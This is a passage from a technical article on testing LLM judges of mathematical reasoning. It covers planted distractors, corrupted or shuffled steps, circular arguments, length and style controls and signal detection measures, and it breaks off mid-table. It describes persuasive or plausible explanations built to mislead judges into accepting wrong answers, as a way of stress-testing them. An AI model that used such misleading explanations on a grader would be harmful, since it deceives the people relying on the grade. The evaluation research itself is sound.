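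No rubric in the pencil table gives a reason to score the longer chain higher, because validity and answer correctness haven't changed and concision has got worse. But the fault may lie in averaging the step scores rather than in how the model judges each step. A perfect judge that gives 1 to every valid step and 0 to every false one would score a chain with two valid steps out of three at 0.67. Adding two true restatements would raise the score to 0.80, a 20% increase, even though the judge assessed every step correctly. Half the chains in the experiment started with a planted error, so some of the 47.6% could have come about this way.

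If a judge's scores can't go above 1, a chain that starts above about 0.91 can't meet the threshold of a 10% rise. The rate is therefore of little use for chains that the judge already scored highly, and it would be more informative if the researchers reported it separately for right and wrong solutions.

Multiplying the step scores avoids this form of inflation. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by the probability that every step is correct, which they calculate as the product of the step probabilities. An extra factor can't exceed 1, so an inserted step can raise the product only by raising the scores of other steps. The three pencil rewards multiply to 0.324, and the two restatements lower this to 0.292, even though they don't make the reasoning less valid. Each further harmless sentence would lower it more. A tester therefore needs to record how the judge combines its step scores,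 because the same model can look too generous with one method and too harsh with another. In *EST-PRM*, all five models used the mean.

### True facts, then false ones

It is harder to separate irrelevance from falsehood, because a false insertion usually also differs from a true one in topic and length. An experiment in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* mostly avoids this problem. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 500 factual questions, 44.8% of them correctly. The researchers then added the same four sentences of general knowledge to the start of each reasoning chain. These sentences covered the Earth's orbit, the freezing and boiling points of water, the number of bones in an adult, and the largest ocean and highest mountain.

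They then made the sentences false one after another by changing a number or a word. For example, they changed the length of a year to 100 days and the freezing point of water to 10 degrees. They gave the judge the question, the chain and the answer, and asked whether it was certain that the answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge passed.

| What the judge saw | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-8B |
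|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 50.6 | 45.2 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 74.8 |
| Answer and original chain | 48.6 | 24.4 | 91.0 | 87.4 | 97.2 |
| Chain with four true sentences | 18.4 | 1.0 | 61.0 | 58.0 | 92.8 |
| One of the four made false | 13.4 | 1.0 | 58.8 | 55.0 | 95.0 |
| Two made false | 8.6 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 88.6 |
| Labelled "three false" | 7.8 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 87.6 |
| Labelled "all false" | 23.4 | 0.0 | 47.6 | 53.2 | 95.2 |

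For every judge except Llama3-8B, most of the drop came from adding true but irrelevant sentences. GPT-4o fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when they were added, and only another five points when one of them was made false. Irrelevance alone was enough to make these judges reject answers, at least when it was this blatant.

More falsehoods did not reliably lead to more rejections. The last two rows need some caution because the paper prints four false sentences in the inserted text labelled "three" and three in the one labelled "all". The labels may have been swapped in the printed texts, the results or both. Swapping the two rows doesn't produce a steady decline either, since GPT-4o would go from 8.6% up to 23.4% and back down to 7.8%. The two Qwen judges also have identical figures in two neighbouring rows, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The comparison between four true sentences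 and one false sentence is the safest to use because these problems don't affect it.

The judges' task was to assess the answer, so the correct verdict on each answer was the same in every row. Some judges must have rejected many correct answers. With four true sentences in the chain, GPT-4o passed 18.4% of the answers when 44.8% were correct, so it rejected at least 59% of the correct ones, even if every answer it passed was correct. The same calculation gives at least 97% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Qwen3-8B had been passing far too many answers (91.0%), so its drop to 61.0% brought it closer to the true proportion, but pass rates alone can't show whether the answers it stopped passing were wrong.

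The judges' lower certainty is defensible, because the prompt told them to say "certain" only if they were sure. A reader might fairly trust a source less if its reasoning about a music video opens with the boiling point of water. The researchers see a case both for and against letting the reasoning influence a verdict on the answer. But the inserted sentences have no bearing on whether the answer is true, so a tester who wants a verdict on the answer alone should ask whether it is correct, not how certain the judge is. If the rubric had asked about relevance, GPT-4o's drop to 18.4% would have been a success.

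The position of the sentences also made a large difference. When the four true sentences came at the end of the chain instead of the beginning, GPT-4o passed 39.2% of the answers and Qwen3-8B passed 86.0%, both much closer to their figures for the original chains. Qwen3-32B passed slightly more answers than with the original chains, 88.8% against 85.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly everything in either case. A test set that puts every distractor at the end would make GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B look far steadier than one that puts the same sentences at the start.

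## How are the reasoning steps themselves corrupted?

Some edits damage the core of the chain, which a distractor leaves intact. The tester replaces, deletes or shuffles steps, removes a fact that the chain relies on, or makes the argument circular. The final answer often stays correct, so a judge that checks only the answer will miss the damage. The table applies each edit to the pencil chain (3 × 12 = 36, 36 + 5 = 41, 41 − 6 = 35).

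| Edit | Pencil example | What stays fixed | When is the damage certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a step | "36 − 5 = 31, so she starts with 31 pencils" replaces the addition | All other steps | When a check shows that the new step is false or doesn't follow |
| Delete a step | The addition disappears | The wording and order of the other steps | When a reader can't supply the step |
| Shuffle the steps | The subtraction comes first | Every sentence, but not the order | When a step comes before one that it uses |
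| Remove a premise | The problem no longer gives the number of pencils in a box | The whole chain | When the problem has no answer without the premise |
| Argue in a circle | "She has 35 left, so she started with 35 + 6 = 41" replaces the first two steps | The subtraction and the answer | When the graph of the chain contains a loop |

Any of these edits can turn out to be harmless, so each one needs a check.

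### Replacing a step

For C²-Faith, Mittal and Arike pick one step at random between 30% and 90% of the way through a chain, so that a judge can't succeed by reading only the beginning or the end. To make the step illogical, the prompt for the rewriting model suggests flipping a comparison, swapping two quantities, adding an unwarranted assumption or applying the wrong rule. The later steps stay the same, so in the pencil chain the total would come out as 31, but a later step would still subtract 6 from 41.

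Asking a model for an illogical step doesn't guarantee one. One of the printed examples changes "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is also true. This damages the chain only if the solution needs 5!, and a judge that has read only the earlier steps may have no reason to object. Mittal and Arike argue that the rewrites worked because all three judges caught the same 79.8% of them. But this relies on the judges to validate their own test, and any harmless rewrites are probably among the rest. The best judge on this task overall, o4-mini, missed 36 of the 450 replaced steps (8%), so even a dozen harmless rewrites would noticeably change its miss rate. For arithmetic steps, a program could evaluate the new equation and compare its result with the value that later steps use.

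o4-mini caught 93% to 95% of the steps in which only a number or an operator had changed, but 81% of the 37 steps that the corrupting model had moderately reworded. It also did worse on steps with few mathematical symbols, where it had to judge whether a sentence was plausible instead of checking a calculation.

### Detection minus false alarms

Mittal and Arike gave the judges two tasks. In the first, the judge was given the chain up to the target step and judged whether that step followed from the earlier ones. In the second, it was given the whole chain and had to identify the first faulty step, if there was one. They also ran both tasks on the unedited chains to count false alarms.

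| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced steps flagged | 94.7 | 92.0 | 82.7 |
| Original steps flagged | 29.6 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| Difference | 65.1 | 81.6 | 71.3 |
| Edited chains flagged | 88.4 | 94.2 | 89.3 |
| Unedited chains flagged | 49.3 | 40.4 | 54.9 |
| Difference | 39.1 | 53.8 | 34.4 |
| Faulty step named exactly | 55.8 | 68.0 | 57.6 |

On single steps, subtraction moves DeepSeek-V3.1 from first place to last. To see why subtraction is reasonable, let $D$ be the share of corrupted steps that a judge flags and $F$ the share of good steps that it flags. A judge that flags steps at random has $D = F$, so its difference is zero. If half the steps in a test are corrupted, the judge's accuracy is

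$$\frac{D + (1 - F)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{D - F}{2},$$

so ranking judges by $D - F$ is the same as ranking them by accuracy on a balanced test.

Real chains rarely contain as many faulty steps as sound ones. If only 5% of steps were faulty, then at the rates in the table, 32% of the steps that o4-mini flags would be faulty, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1 and 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1. False alarms therefore matter more in ordinary use than the subtraction suggests. Mittal and Arike suggest that combining the judges could raise detection above 98%, but if a flag from any one judge were enough, the combined false alarm rate would be at least 29.6%, which is the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

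Locating the fault was much harder than detecting it. A whole chain gives the judge many more opportunities for a false alarm than a single step does. If o4-mini had a 10.4% chance of wrongly flagging each good step, independently of the others, it would flag 76% of sound 13-step chains, so the observed 40.4% is not surprisingly high. When the judges named the wrong step, they tended to name one too early in the chain. Mittal and Arike think a judge stops at the first suspicious step. Because the judges flagged so many unedited chains, these early answers are probably often the same kind of false alarm.

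Some of the false alarms may occur because the prompts include the steps but not the problem. The prompt for single steps also requires that all the information needed to derive the step be present in the earlier ones. By that rule, "36 + 5 = 41" is unsupported, because the 5 appears only in the problem. The judges can still be compared with each other, since they all had the same prompts, but a judge that can read the problem could have a considerably lower false alarm rate.

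### Deleting steps

The other half of C²-Faith tests whether a judge detects missing reasoning. Mittal and Arike removed a random 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the same middle region, which produced 1,800 shortened chains. A chain of median length (13 steps) has eight steps in that region and loses one, three, four or six of them. The judge rated how much of the necessary reasoning was present, from 0 for none to 4 for all of it. The table shows the mean ratings.

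| Middle steps removed | Reference score | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

Every judge gave higher scores than the reference. However, the reference scores come from GPT-4.1, which is also one of the judges. To produce them, it was also shown the original chain and a list of the removed steps. Mittal and Arike reply that o4-mini's averages were closer to the references than GPT-4.1's averages as a judge. This makes it unlikely that the references favour GPT-4.1, but it doesn't show that they are right. A model given a list of removed steps may deduct points for each one, including steps that any reader could supply.

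An average near 3 after removing 70% of the middle steps is less generous than it sounds, because the median chain still has seven of its 13 steps and the rubric defines a 3 as most of the relevant steps being present. Between 10% and 30% removal, the median chain loses two more steps, but DeepSeek-V3.1's average falls by only 0.04. This small drop is better evidence of a real weakness because it doesn't depend on the references.

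Deleting steps at random doesn't guarantee a damaged reasoning chain, because even a useful step may be easy to reconstruct. For example, anyone who has read the pencil problem can immediately restore "36 + 5 = 41".

### Shuffling steps

The other edits all appear in VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), a dataset of mathematics problems from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,001 flawed solutions that keep the original final answers. They are split roughly evenly among solutions with a missing step, shuffled steps, a missing premise or circular reasoning. The researchers checked all of them by hand.

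Shuffling the steps of a reasoning chain keeps every sentence but can leave the reasoning valid, because some new orders work as well as the original. Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026), in *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, note that a proof's graph of dependencies generally allows several valid orders. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, produce harmless reorderings as training data. Their program builds each new order by repeatedly picking any step whose prerequisites have already appeared. They obtained reordered solutions for 619 of 1,001 training problems in one logic dataset, so harmless reorderings are common in at least some kinds of reasoning.

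The risk of a harmless shuffle depends on the shape of the graph. If a chain of $n$ steps has $e$ valid orders, including the original, the chance that a random change of order does no damage is

$$\frac{e - 1}{n! - 1}.$$

The pencil chain has only one valid order, so any reordering damages it. A chain that works out four separate bills and then adds them up has 24 valid orders out of 120, because the bills can come in any order before the total. About one shuffle in five would therefore be harmless (23 of the 119 orders other than the original). A tester can exclude harmless shuffles by requiring at least one step to come before a step it depends on.

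A valid order of steps may still be hard to follow. Lindsay and colleagues give the example of a proof from the Metamath library whose first step introduces an expression that the proof doesn't use again until 47 steps later. The generation rubric therefore has to specify whether shuffling the steps must break the logic or only make the chain harder to read.

### Removing a premise

For this edit, the tester changes the problem and leaves the solution alone. In a simple example from VAIR's grading instructions, half of a class of 24 students are reading, a third are playing board games, and the question is how many are doing homework. The edited problem keeps only the question. The solution still uses the 24, the half and the third, so its calculations are correct but rely on numbers that the problem no longer gives.

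Removing a premise can make a problem unsolvable or only change its answer. The pencil problem has no answer if the tester removes the number of pencils in a box, but removing the five loose pencils changes the answer to 30. The chain's answer of 35 is then wrong, and a judge can catch it by solving the new problem. A tester who wants to isolate faulty reasoning therefore needs to confirm that the problem has become unsolvable. The judge's prompt must also include the problem, so C²-Faith's prompts for replaced steps, which omit it, would not work here.

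### Arguing in a circle

Circularity is an unusual flaw because it doesn't make an argument logically invalid. If the premise and the conclusion are the same proposition, the conclusion follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry therefore classes begging the question as an epistemic fallacy rather than a logical one, because the argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion. A judge whose rubric covers only whether each step follows could accept a circular chain without making a mistake.

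The pencil table contains a tightly matched circular version, in which the chain derives 41 from 35 and then 35 from 41. Both equations are true, but nothing in the problem supports either number. A program can find the loop in the graph.

Sun and colleagues make circular solutions with far fewer constraints. They ask Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to write a new solution in confident academic language that asserts the right answer without deriving it. Only the problem and the answer stay fixed, so a judge could react to the pompous style instead of the circularity. Also, not every solution is clearly empty. In one problem, Jeff has 60 cars and trucks, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also says that 20 is the only number that, when doubled to give the number of cars, completes the total of 60. OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra gave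 it full marks because this amounts to a valid equation. Sun and colleagues count that as an invented excuse, since the solution never writes the equation down. The judge's reading has some merit, because the solution states the right condition and 20 satisfies it, but the solution shows no working.

The word "circular" can also refer to a harmless edit. In Lee and Yu's dataset, a circular step returns to a fact that the chain has already established. The step is unnecessary, but the original derivation is still there. Lee and Yu checked 30 circular edits by hand, and none changed the logic of the solution. Two datasets can therefore use the same name for edits that a judge should grade in opposite ways.

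### Wrong reasoning with a right answer

Sun and colleagues tested nine reasoning models as judges. Each model graded solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting a flaw. Two control sets contained 861 solutions each, one with sound reasoning and right answers, the other with faulty reasoning and wrong answers. In the November 2026 version of the paper, every model gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of those with wrong answers.

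The models did much worse when faulty reasoning came with a right answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 83.4%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 78.9%. GPT 5 scored 51.6%, and OpenAI's older o1 scored 25.2%. These models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems.

For comparison, 195 people in the United States, recruited online, each solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They detected 74.5% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer. The comparison somewhat favors the human participants, because all their problems came from grade-school mathematics, while the models also graded harder competition problems and did worse on them.

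Comparing people with the models also requires the control sets. Three of the four possible grades count as detecting a flaw, so random grading would detect 75% of the flaws, slightly more than the participants' 74.5%. But the participants gave full marks to 83.1% of the sound solutions, which random grading would do only 25% of the time. Subtracting the participants' false alarm rate of 16.9% from their detection rate leaves 57.6%. The same calculation gives between 42% and 48% for GPT 5 and between 74% and 80% for Claude Fable 5, using the range of false alarm rates across the nine models. People still did better than GPT 5, but by a smaller margin than in the raw scores, and Claude Fable 5 did better than people.

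The overall scores hide large differences between flaws. The table shows the percentage that three models with downloadable weights detected.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7 | 88.3 | 100.0 |
| Missing premise | 68.2 | 63.0 | 73.2 |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8 | 17.2 | 50.0 |
| Missing step | 41.1 | 13.7 | 37.5 |

The nine larger reasoning models had a similar pattern. They caught most circular solutions, but many had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a judge trained to score individual steps, caught 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step. People were also close to chance on missing steps, which matters for any audit that relies on human graders.

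### Does the right answer bias the verdict?

Sun and colleagues argue that a right answer biases judges towards approval, based partly on the judges' written reasoning. On many flawed solutions, a judge first solved the problem itself and confirmed that the answers matched, then overlooked the flaw or excused it. Another model classified this reasoning and agreed with human labels on only about three quarters of a sample of 100, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

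They also used causal patching on four open models. They took flawed solutions that the model had judged correct, changed the final answer from $N$ to $N + 1$, and recorded the model's internal activations at the answer. Then they ran the model on the original solution again, replacing its activations at the answer with the recorded ones. The verdict changed to "incorrect" in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. The rates were similar for all kinds of flaw.

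This shows that the answer strongly affects the verdict, but any competent grader should reject a solution with a wrong answer. The experiment would show that the right answer had been hiding the flaw only if the judge started objecting to the flaw itself. In one printed example, the patched model rejects a solution because a coefficient should be 21, not 22, and doesn't mention the circular reasoning. The researchers still categorise this as the judge spotting and penalising the flaw. The experiment would be more convincing if it counted only changed verdicts that cite the planted flaw.

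The control sets don't settle the matter either, because they vary more than the answer. Their solutions with wrong answers contain ordinary mistakes, such as bad arithmetic, instead of shuffled or missing steps. A bias towards right answers probably explains some of the failures, but it can't explain them all, because the same judges reject most circular solutions with right answers.

The judges may also register some of the edits without marking them as faults. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations whether the reasoning was sound. On shuffled solutions, the probe for Qwen3-4B was right 84% of the time, while the model's own verdicts were right only 17% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the model detects the flaw and then excuses it. But a probe trained on labelled examples may only have learned to recognise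 disorder, which a model can register without judging the reasoning invalid. In the same paper, probes also did little better than chance on solutions the model had wrongly accepted, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' interpretation.

### An error, or another standard?

Published instructions for judges differ on how to treat gaps in reasoning. Under the rubric in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a judge ignores omitted routine algebra and counts a gap only if the rest of the proof depends on the missing step and a competent reader couldn't fill it in by standard methods. A prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) is much stricter and lists skipping intermediate steps as a flaw even when the answer is right. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) falls between the two, with separate categories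 for a "critical error" and a "justification gap". This seems the most useful approach for a test, because a judge can report a gap without treating it like a false statement.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether a proof is valid. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013) asked 109 mathematicians whether a calculus argument was a valid proof and found substantial disagreement. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds after hearing another mathematician's objection. Andersen (*Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, 2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that gaps in proofs are often deliberate.

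Mathematicians can judge the same gap differently depending on who left it. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) showed nine mathematicians some proofs with small omissions. Most accepted the proofs as a colleague's lecture material but were more critical when told that a student had written the same text. Some would also forgive more in an exam than in homework. The sample is tiny and from a single university, but the result suggests that a grading prompt should say who wrote the solution and for what purpose. The VAIR prompt does this by making the judge a teacher marking a student's homework, which calls for a fairly strict standard.

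Whether a judge is wrong to be lenient therefore depends on its instructions. One VAIR solution about a 60-mile bike trip puts the first stop at 20 miles, notes that 40 miles remain, and concludes that the rider travelled 25 miles between stops. It doesn't show the subtraction of the 15 miles after the second stop. DeepSeek R1 noticed the omission, called it minor and gave full marks. The VAIR rubric mentions "logical leaps" as a reason for a low grade, but none of its worked examples loses marks for a missing step. Calling the omission an error seems harsh, since the problem states the 15 miles and any reader can do the subtraction.

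GPT-5.4's verdict on a shuffled solution is harder to defend. The solution adds up a viewer's hours from Monday to Thursday before working out the hours for any of those days. GPT-5.4 described the order as not ideal but gave the solution full marks. Yet in one of the worked examples in its instructions, a scrambled solution gets a 1 because illogical order is a significant error in reasoning. A mathematician might forgive the order, since every step is present, but the judge did not follow its rubric. Open models tested with a shorter prompt also failed to follow their instructions. The prompt says that a solution with logical gaps must fail even if its answer is right, but the models still had a large drop in accuracy on the flawed solutions.

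Some judges recognise a serious fault but penalise it too little. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, GPT-5.2 Pro identified a fatal flaw and still awarded half marks. Under VAIR, this would count as a success, because any deduction is enough. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports the opposite failure in an automatic grader called ProofGrader, which sometimes treats a trivial omission as invalidating everything after it and gives far too low a mark to a proof whose main argument is good.

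A test containing only damaging gaps would reward a judge that objects to every gap. Pairing each damaging edit with a harmless one of the same type prevents this. For deletion, the tester removes a routine calculation from one chain and an indispensable inference from another. For shuffling, one version keeps every step after the steps it uses, and the other puts a step before one it uses. A judge that objects to every missing sentence or change of order will then fail on the harmless versions, and a judge that forgives everything will fail on the damaging ones.

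## How can one tell that a judge reacts to the edit and not to length or style?

Suppose a judge passes the good pencil chain and fails the version with an extra sentence about rows of pencils. It may have recognised that the sentence is irrelevant, or it may mark down any longer solution or any sentence whose tone differs from its neighbours. The tester can't tell which from one pair, so they need control versions that match the corrupted chain in length or style but don't contain its fault.

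Errors planted by a model often change the wording in detectable ways. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined logs of AI agents in which another team had planted one faulty step. They trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step on its own, so it couldn't check whether a step contradicted anything earlier. It found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of the runs from the two agent systems that record their reasoning. In one system, the classifier's largest weights went to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now".

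A judge doesn't necessarily use a trace that a classifier can find. When Xu and Gao had a model paraphrase the faulty steps, GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, both within the margin of error. Paraphrasing the step before the fault, as a control, also made little difference. The test is inconclusive because the paraphrases left most of the trace in place. The classifier still found 273 of 285 faults after paraphrasing.

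Judges trained on the dataset's labels took a shortcut by relying on where the written reasoning stopped. In one agent system, it stopped at the planted error in every run but one. The trained judges found at least 99.7% of the faults, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Untrained judges lost at most 9 points after the same change.

### Control insertions

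Each control below either removes the planted fault while keeping another possible cause of the verdict, such as length or style, or keeps the fault while varying that other cause.

| Control | Pencil example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless lengthening | Add "So she has 41 pencils before giving any away" to the good chain | Added length |
| Unrelated passage | Add an equally long sentence from another problem's solution | Text that has no bearing on the problem |
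| Same-model rewrite | The model that wrote the distractor rewords the good chain | That model's style |
| Reversed order | Show the corrupted chain first, then second | Position |
| Second generator | A different model writes the distractor | The habits of one model |

Whether added text is harmless depends on the rubric. A true restatement is harmless when the judge scores validity, but a judge that scores concision should mark it down. For that judge, the added text must be useful, for example by giving the reason for multiplying 3 by 12.

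Padding can also change the content by accident. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues had a model lengthen scientific claims, and it added phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", which assert something even though they look empty. For 67.4% of a first batch of 46 sentences, a majority of the annotators thought the padding had changed the strength of the claim. Filtering out a fixed list of phrases reduced this to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether a more precise description changes a claim. The team dropped both of its length controls. The judges' average $S$ of 0.945 therefore comes from edits to layout, tone and word order, and is not evidence that they ignore length.

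If an edit replaces text, the tester can match the two versions directly. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) accepts a corrupted step only if its length is within two tokens (words or parts of words) of the original's. For grade-school problems, it also requires the step's perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model) to be at most 1.5 times the original's. An insertion can't meet such a length limit, so the tester has to compare it with a good chain that has also been lengthened.

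Some researchers adjust for length statistically after the test, which gives weaker evidence. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), GPT-4o rated a Gemma model's responses 0.40 lower for empathy on one scale after an intervention on the model. After controlling for length and prompt, the drop was 0.13 and no longer statistically significant. But the intervention had changed the length of the responses, so the adjustment may have removed part of a real effect along with the bias.

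One way to check is to edit a text's length or style directly and have the judge score it again. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) investigated why two Gemma judges disagreed more about some texts than others. Of the observable features, length and style correlated most strongly with the gap between the judges' scores. Yet the gap barely changed when the experimenters shortened 24 of the texts to about 69% of their length, or removed hedging and emphasis without changing the length. The judges also rescored the unedited texts and closely reproduced the original gaps, so random variation between sessions doesn't explain the result.

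To control for style, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o pad and polish the JudgeBench answers it had originally written. C²-Faith has no equivalent control. Its false alarm rates come from unedited steps, so they don't measure whether a judge would also flag a sound step in the corrupting model's wording. Mittal and Arike argue against a style effect on the grounds that detection varied with the type of edit but not with surface similarity. This argument is reasonable but indirect. Having the corrupting model reword some sound steps would test it directly.

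Presentation order matters whenever the judge compares two texts. Li and colleagues compared seven judges on the items that at least one of them had got wrong. The share of these items judged correctly in both orders was 71 percentage points higher for the best judge than for the worst.

### JUPE: the same answer with different explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, built a benchmark called JUPE around controls of this kind. Each item keeps the image, question and candidate answer fixed and varies the explanation. The judge rates the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", without seeing a reference answer. JUPE tests explanations of visual answers, so it is evidence about the method but not about mathematical chains.

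The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke false descriptions. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. It also wrote the explanations, which had to be 80 to 100 words long. Some were plain justifications written after the answer, some were reasoning chains produced together with it, and others were persuasive arguments using one of 41 techniques. The two controls were a generic 76-word text that could accompany almost any image and a reasoning chain taken from another question in the same field.

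The table shows averages over 14 judges. The last two columns use measures defined in the next subsection.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) | Change in $c$ | Change in $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning chain | 28.6 | 11.7 | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 | −0.39 | +0.06 |
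| Generic text | 45.5 | 25.1 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched chain | 74.5 | 54.0 | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Judges rejected wrong answers 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often when the answers came with plausible explanations. Generic text slightly increased rejections, so extra text alone can't explain the drop. Rhetoric doesn't seem to explain it either, since plain justifications had as much effect as persuasive arguments, and the more rhetorical of the 41 techniques were no more effective than the others. The most likely cause is that a plausible explanation gives specific support for the answer.

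The controls have weaknesses. In a small human check, raters gave the generic text 3.2 out of 5 for readability, compared with about 4.8 for the plausible explanations, so it differed in style as well as content. The mismatched chain describes a different chart, which is a good reason for suspicion, and it led the judges to reject more than half of the right answers. An unrelated passage therefore tests how a judge handles irrelevance but is a poor test of length alone.

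Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also rejected fewer right answers. With plain justifications, their accuracy fell 12.7 points on wrong answers and rose 10.7 points on right ones. The same change in behaviour can therefore raise or lower overall accuracy, depending on the mix of answers. At those rates, it would have raised accuracy if more than about 54% of the answers had been right.

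The effect of plausible explanations averaged about 20 points for the eight judges with downloadable weights, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with one. Knowing the correct answer protected judges only partly. On 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers, the judges could answer 93.2% themselves, yet persuasive arguments lowered their rejection rate from 84% to about 77%. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but the results ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B to a loss of one point for InternVL3.5-8B.

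### Discriminability and decision criterion

A judge may reject fewer bad chains because it has become worse at recognising them, or because it has become more willing to accept any chain. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each chain gives the judge some amount of evidence of soundness, and that the judge accepts the chain if this amount exceeds a threshold. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence from good chains and from corrupted ones. The decision criterion, $c$, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

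Let $D$ be the share of corrupted chains that the judge rejects and $F$ the share of good chains that it rejects. Let $z$ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. Then

$$d' = z(D) - z(F), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(D) + z(F)\right].$$

A lower $c$ means a more lenient judge. The textbook formula in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) has a minus sign in front of the factor of one half, so its $c$ has the opposite sign if "reject" counts as the positive response.

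In this invented example, a judge grades 100 corrupted and 100 good chains, then grades them again with a change in presentation. The table gives two possible outcomes.

| | Corrupted chains rejected | Good chains rejected | $d'$ | $c$ | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 84% |
| Judge becomes more lenient | 69 | 7 | 1.97 | −0.49 | 81% |
| Judge becomes less able | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 69% |

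Whether the judge has become more lenient or less able, it catches 69 corrupted chains instead of 84. Only its verdicts on the good chains distinguish the two cases. A more lenient judge raises fewer false alarms than before and separates good chains from corrupted ones about as well, so a stricter threshold would restore its performance, but no threshold would do that for a less able judge.

JUPE's average judge resembles the lenient one. Plausible explanations lowered $c$ by about 0.4 and hardly changed $d'$. For plain justifications, though, the data are still compatible with a drop in $d'$ of around 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.16 to +0.26, and the average rejection rates imply a starting $d'$ of only about 0.5.

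Added text can also make judges stricter. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks the assistant claimed to have made. The models wrongly rejected 39% of sound recommendations that had no such account and 60% of those with a detailed one. Length is an unlikely cause, because an even longer account that added a claim of verification didn't raise the rate further. Labelling each review with its restaurant also cut wrongful rejections by 21 to 32 percentage points for the three most affected models, even though the account stayed the same.

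*Beyond Accuracy* attributes the change entirely to the criterion, but its estimate of $d'$ is fragile. The models caught almost every planted error, and when the detection rate is near 100%, a few verdicts can change $z$ considerably. Misses fell from about four in 285 to none. If those four had remained, $d'$ would have fallen from 2.4 to about 1.9 instead of rising to 2.7. The increase in false alarms is well supported, but measuring $d'$ reliably requires errors that judges miss fairly often.

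Both formulas also assume that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for good and corrupted chains. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a method that avoids this assumption. The tester collects confidence ratings, treats each rating level as a separate threshold, and plots the resulting pairs of $D$ and $F$ as a curve. The area under the curve measures discriminability without assuming any distribution.

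### Three ways to score a pair

A tester can ask the judge to choose the better chain, have it grade each chain alone, or grade each alone and count the pair only if both verdicts are right. Choosing takes the threshold out of the measurement. If the evidence for the two chains is independent, the difference between them has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the chance of choosing correctly is

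$$\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The judge in the example would choose correctly in about 92% of pairs both before and after it became lenient. Graded separately, its correct verdicts fall from 84% to 81%. The share of pairs with both verdicts right falls from 71% to 64%, if its errors on the two chains are independent.

The three rules can also rank judges differently. Suppose judges A and B each grade 100 pairs.

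| Result | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
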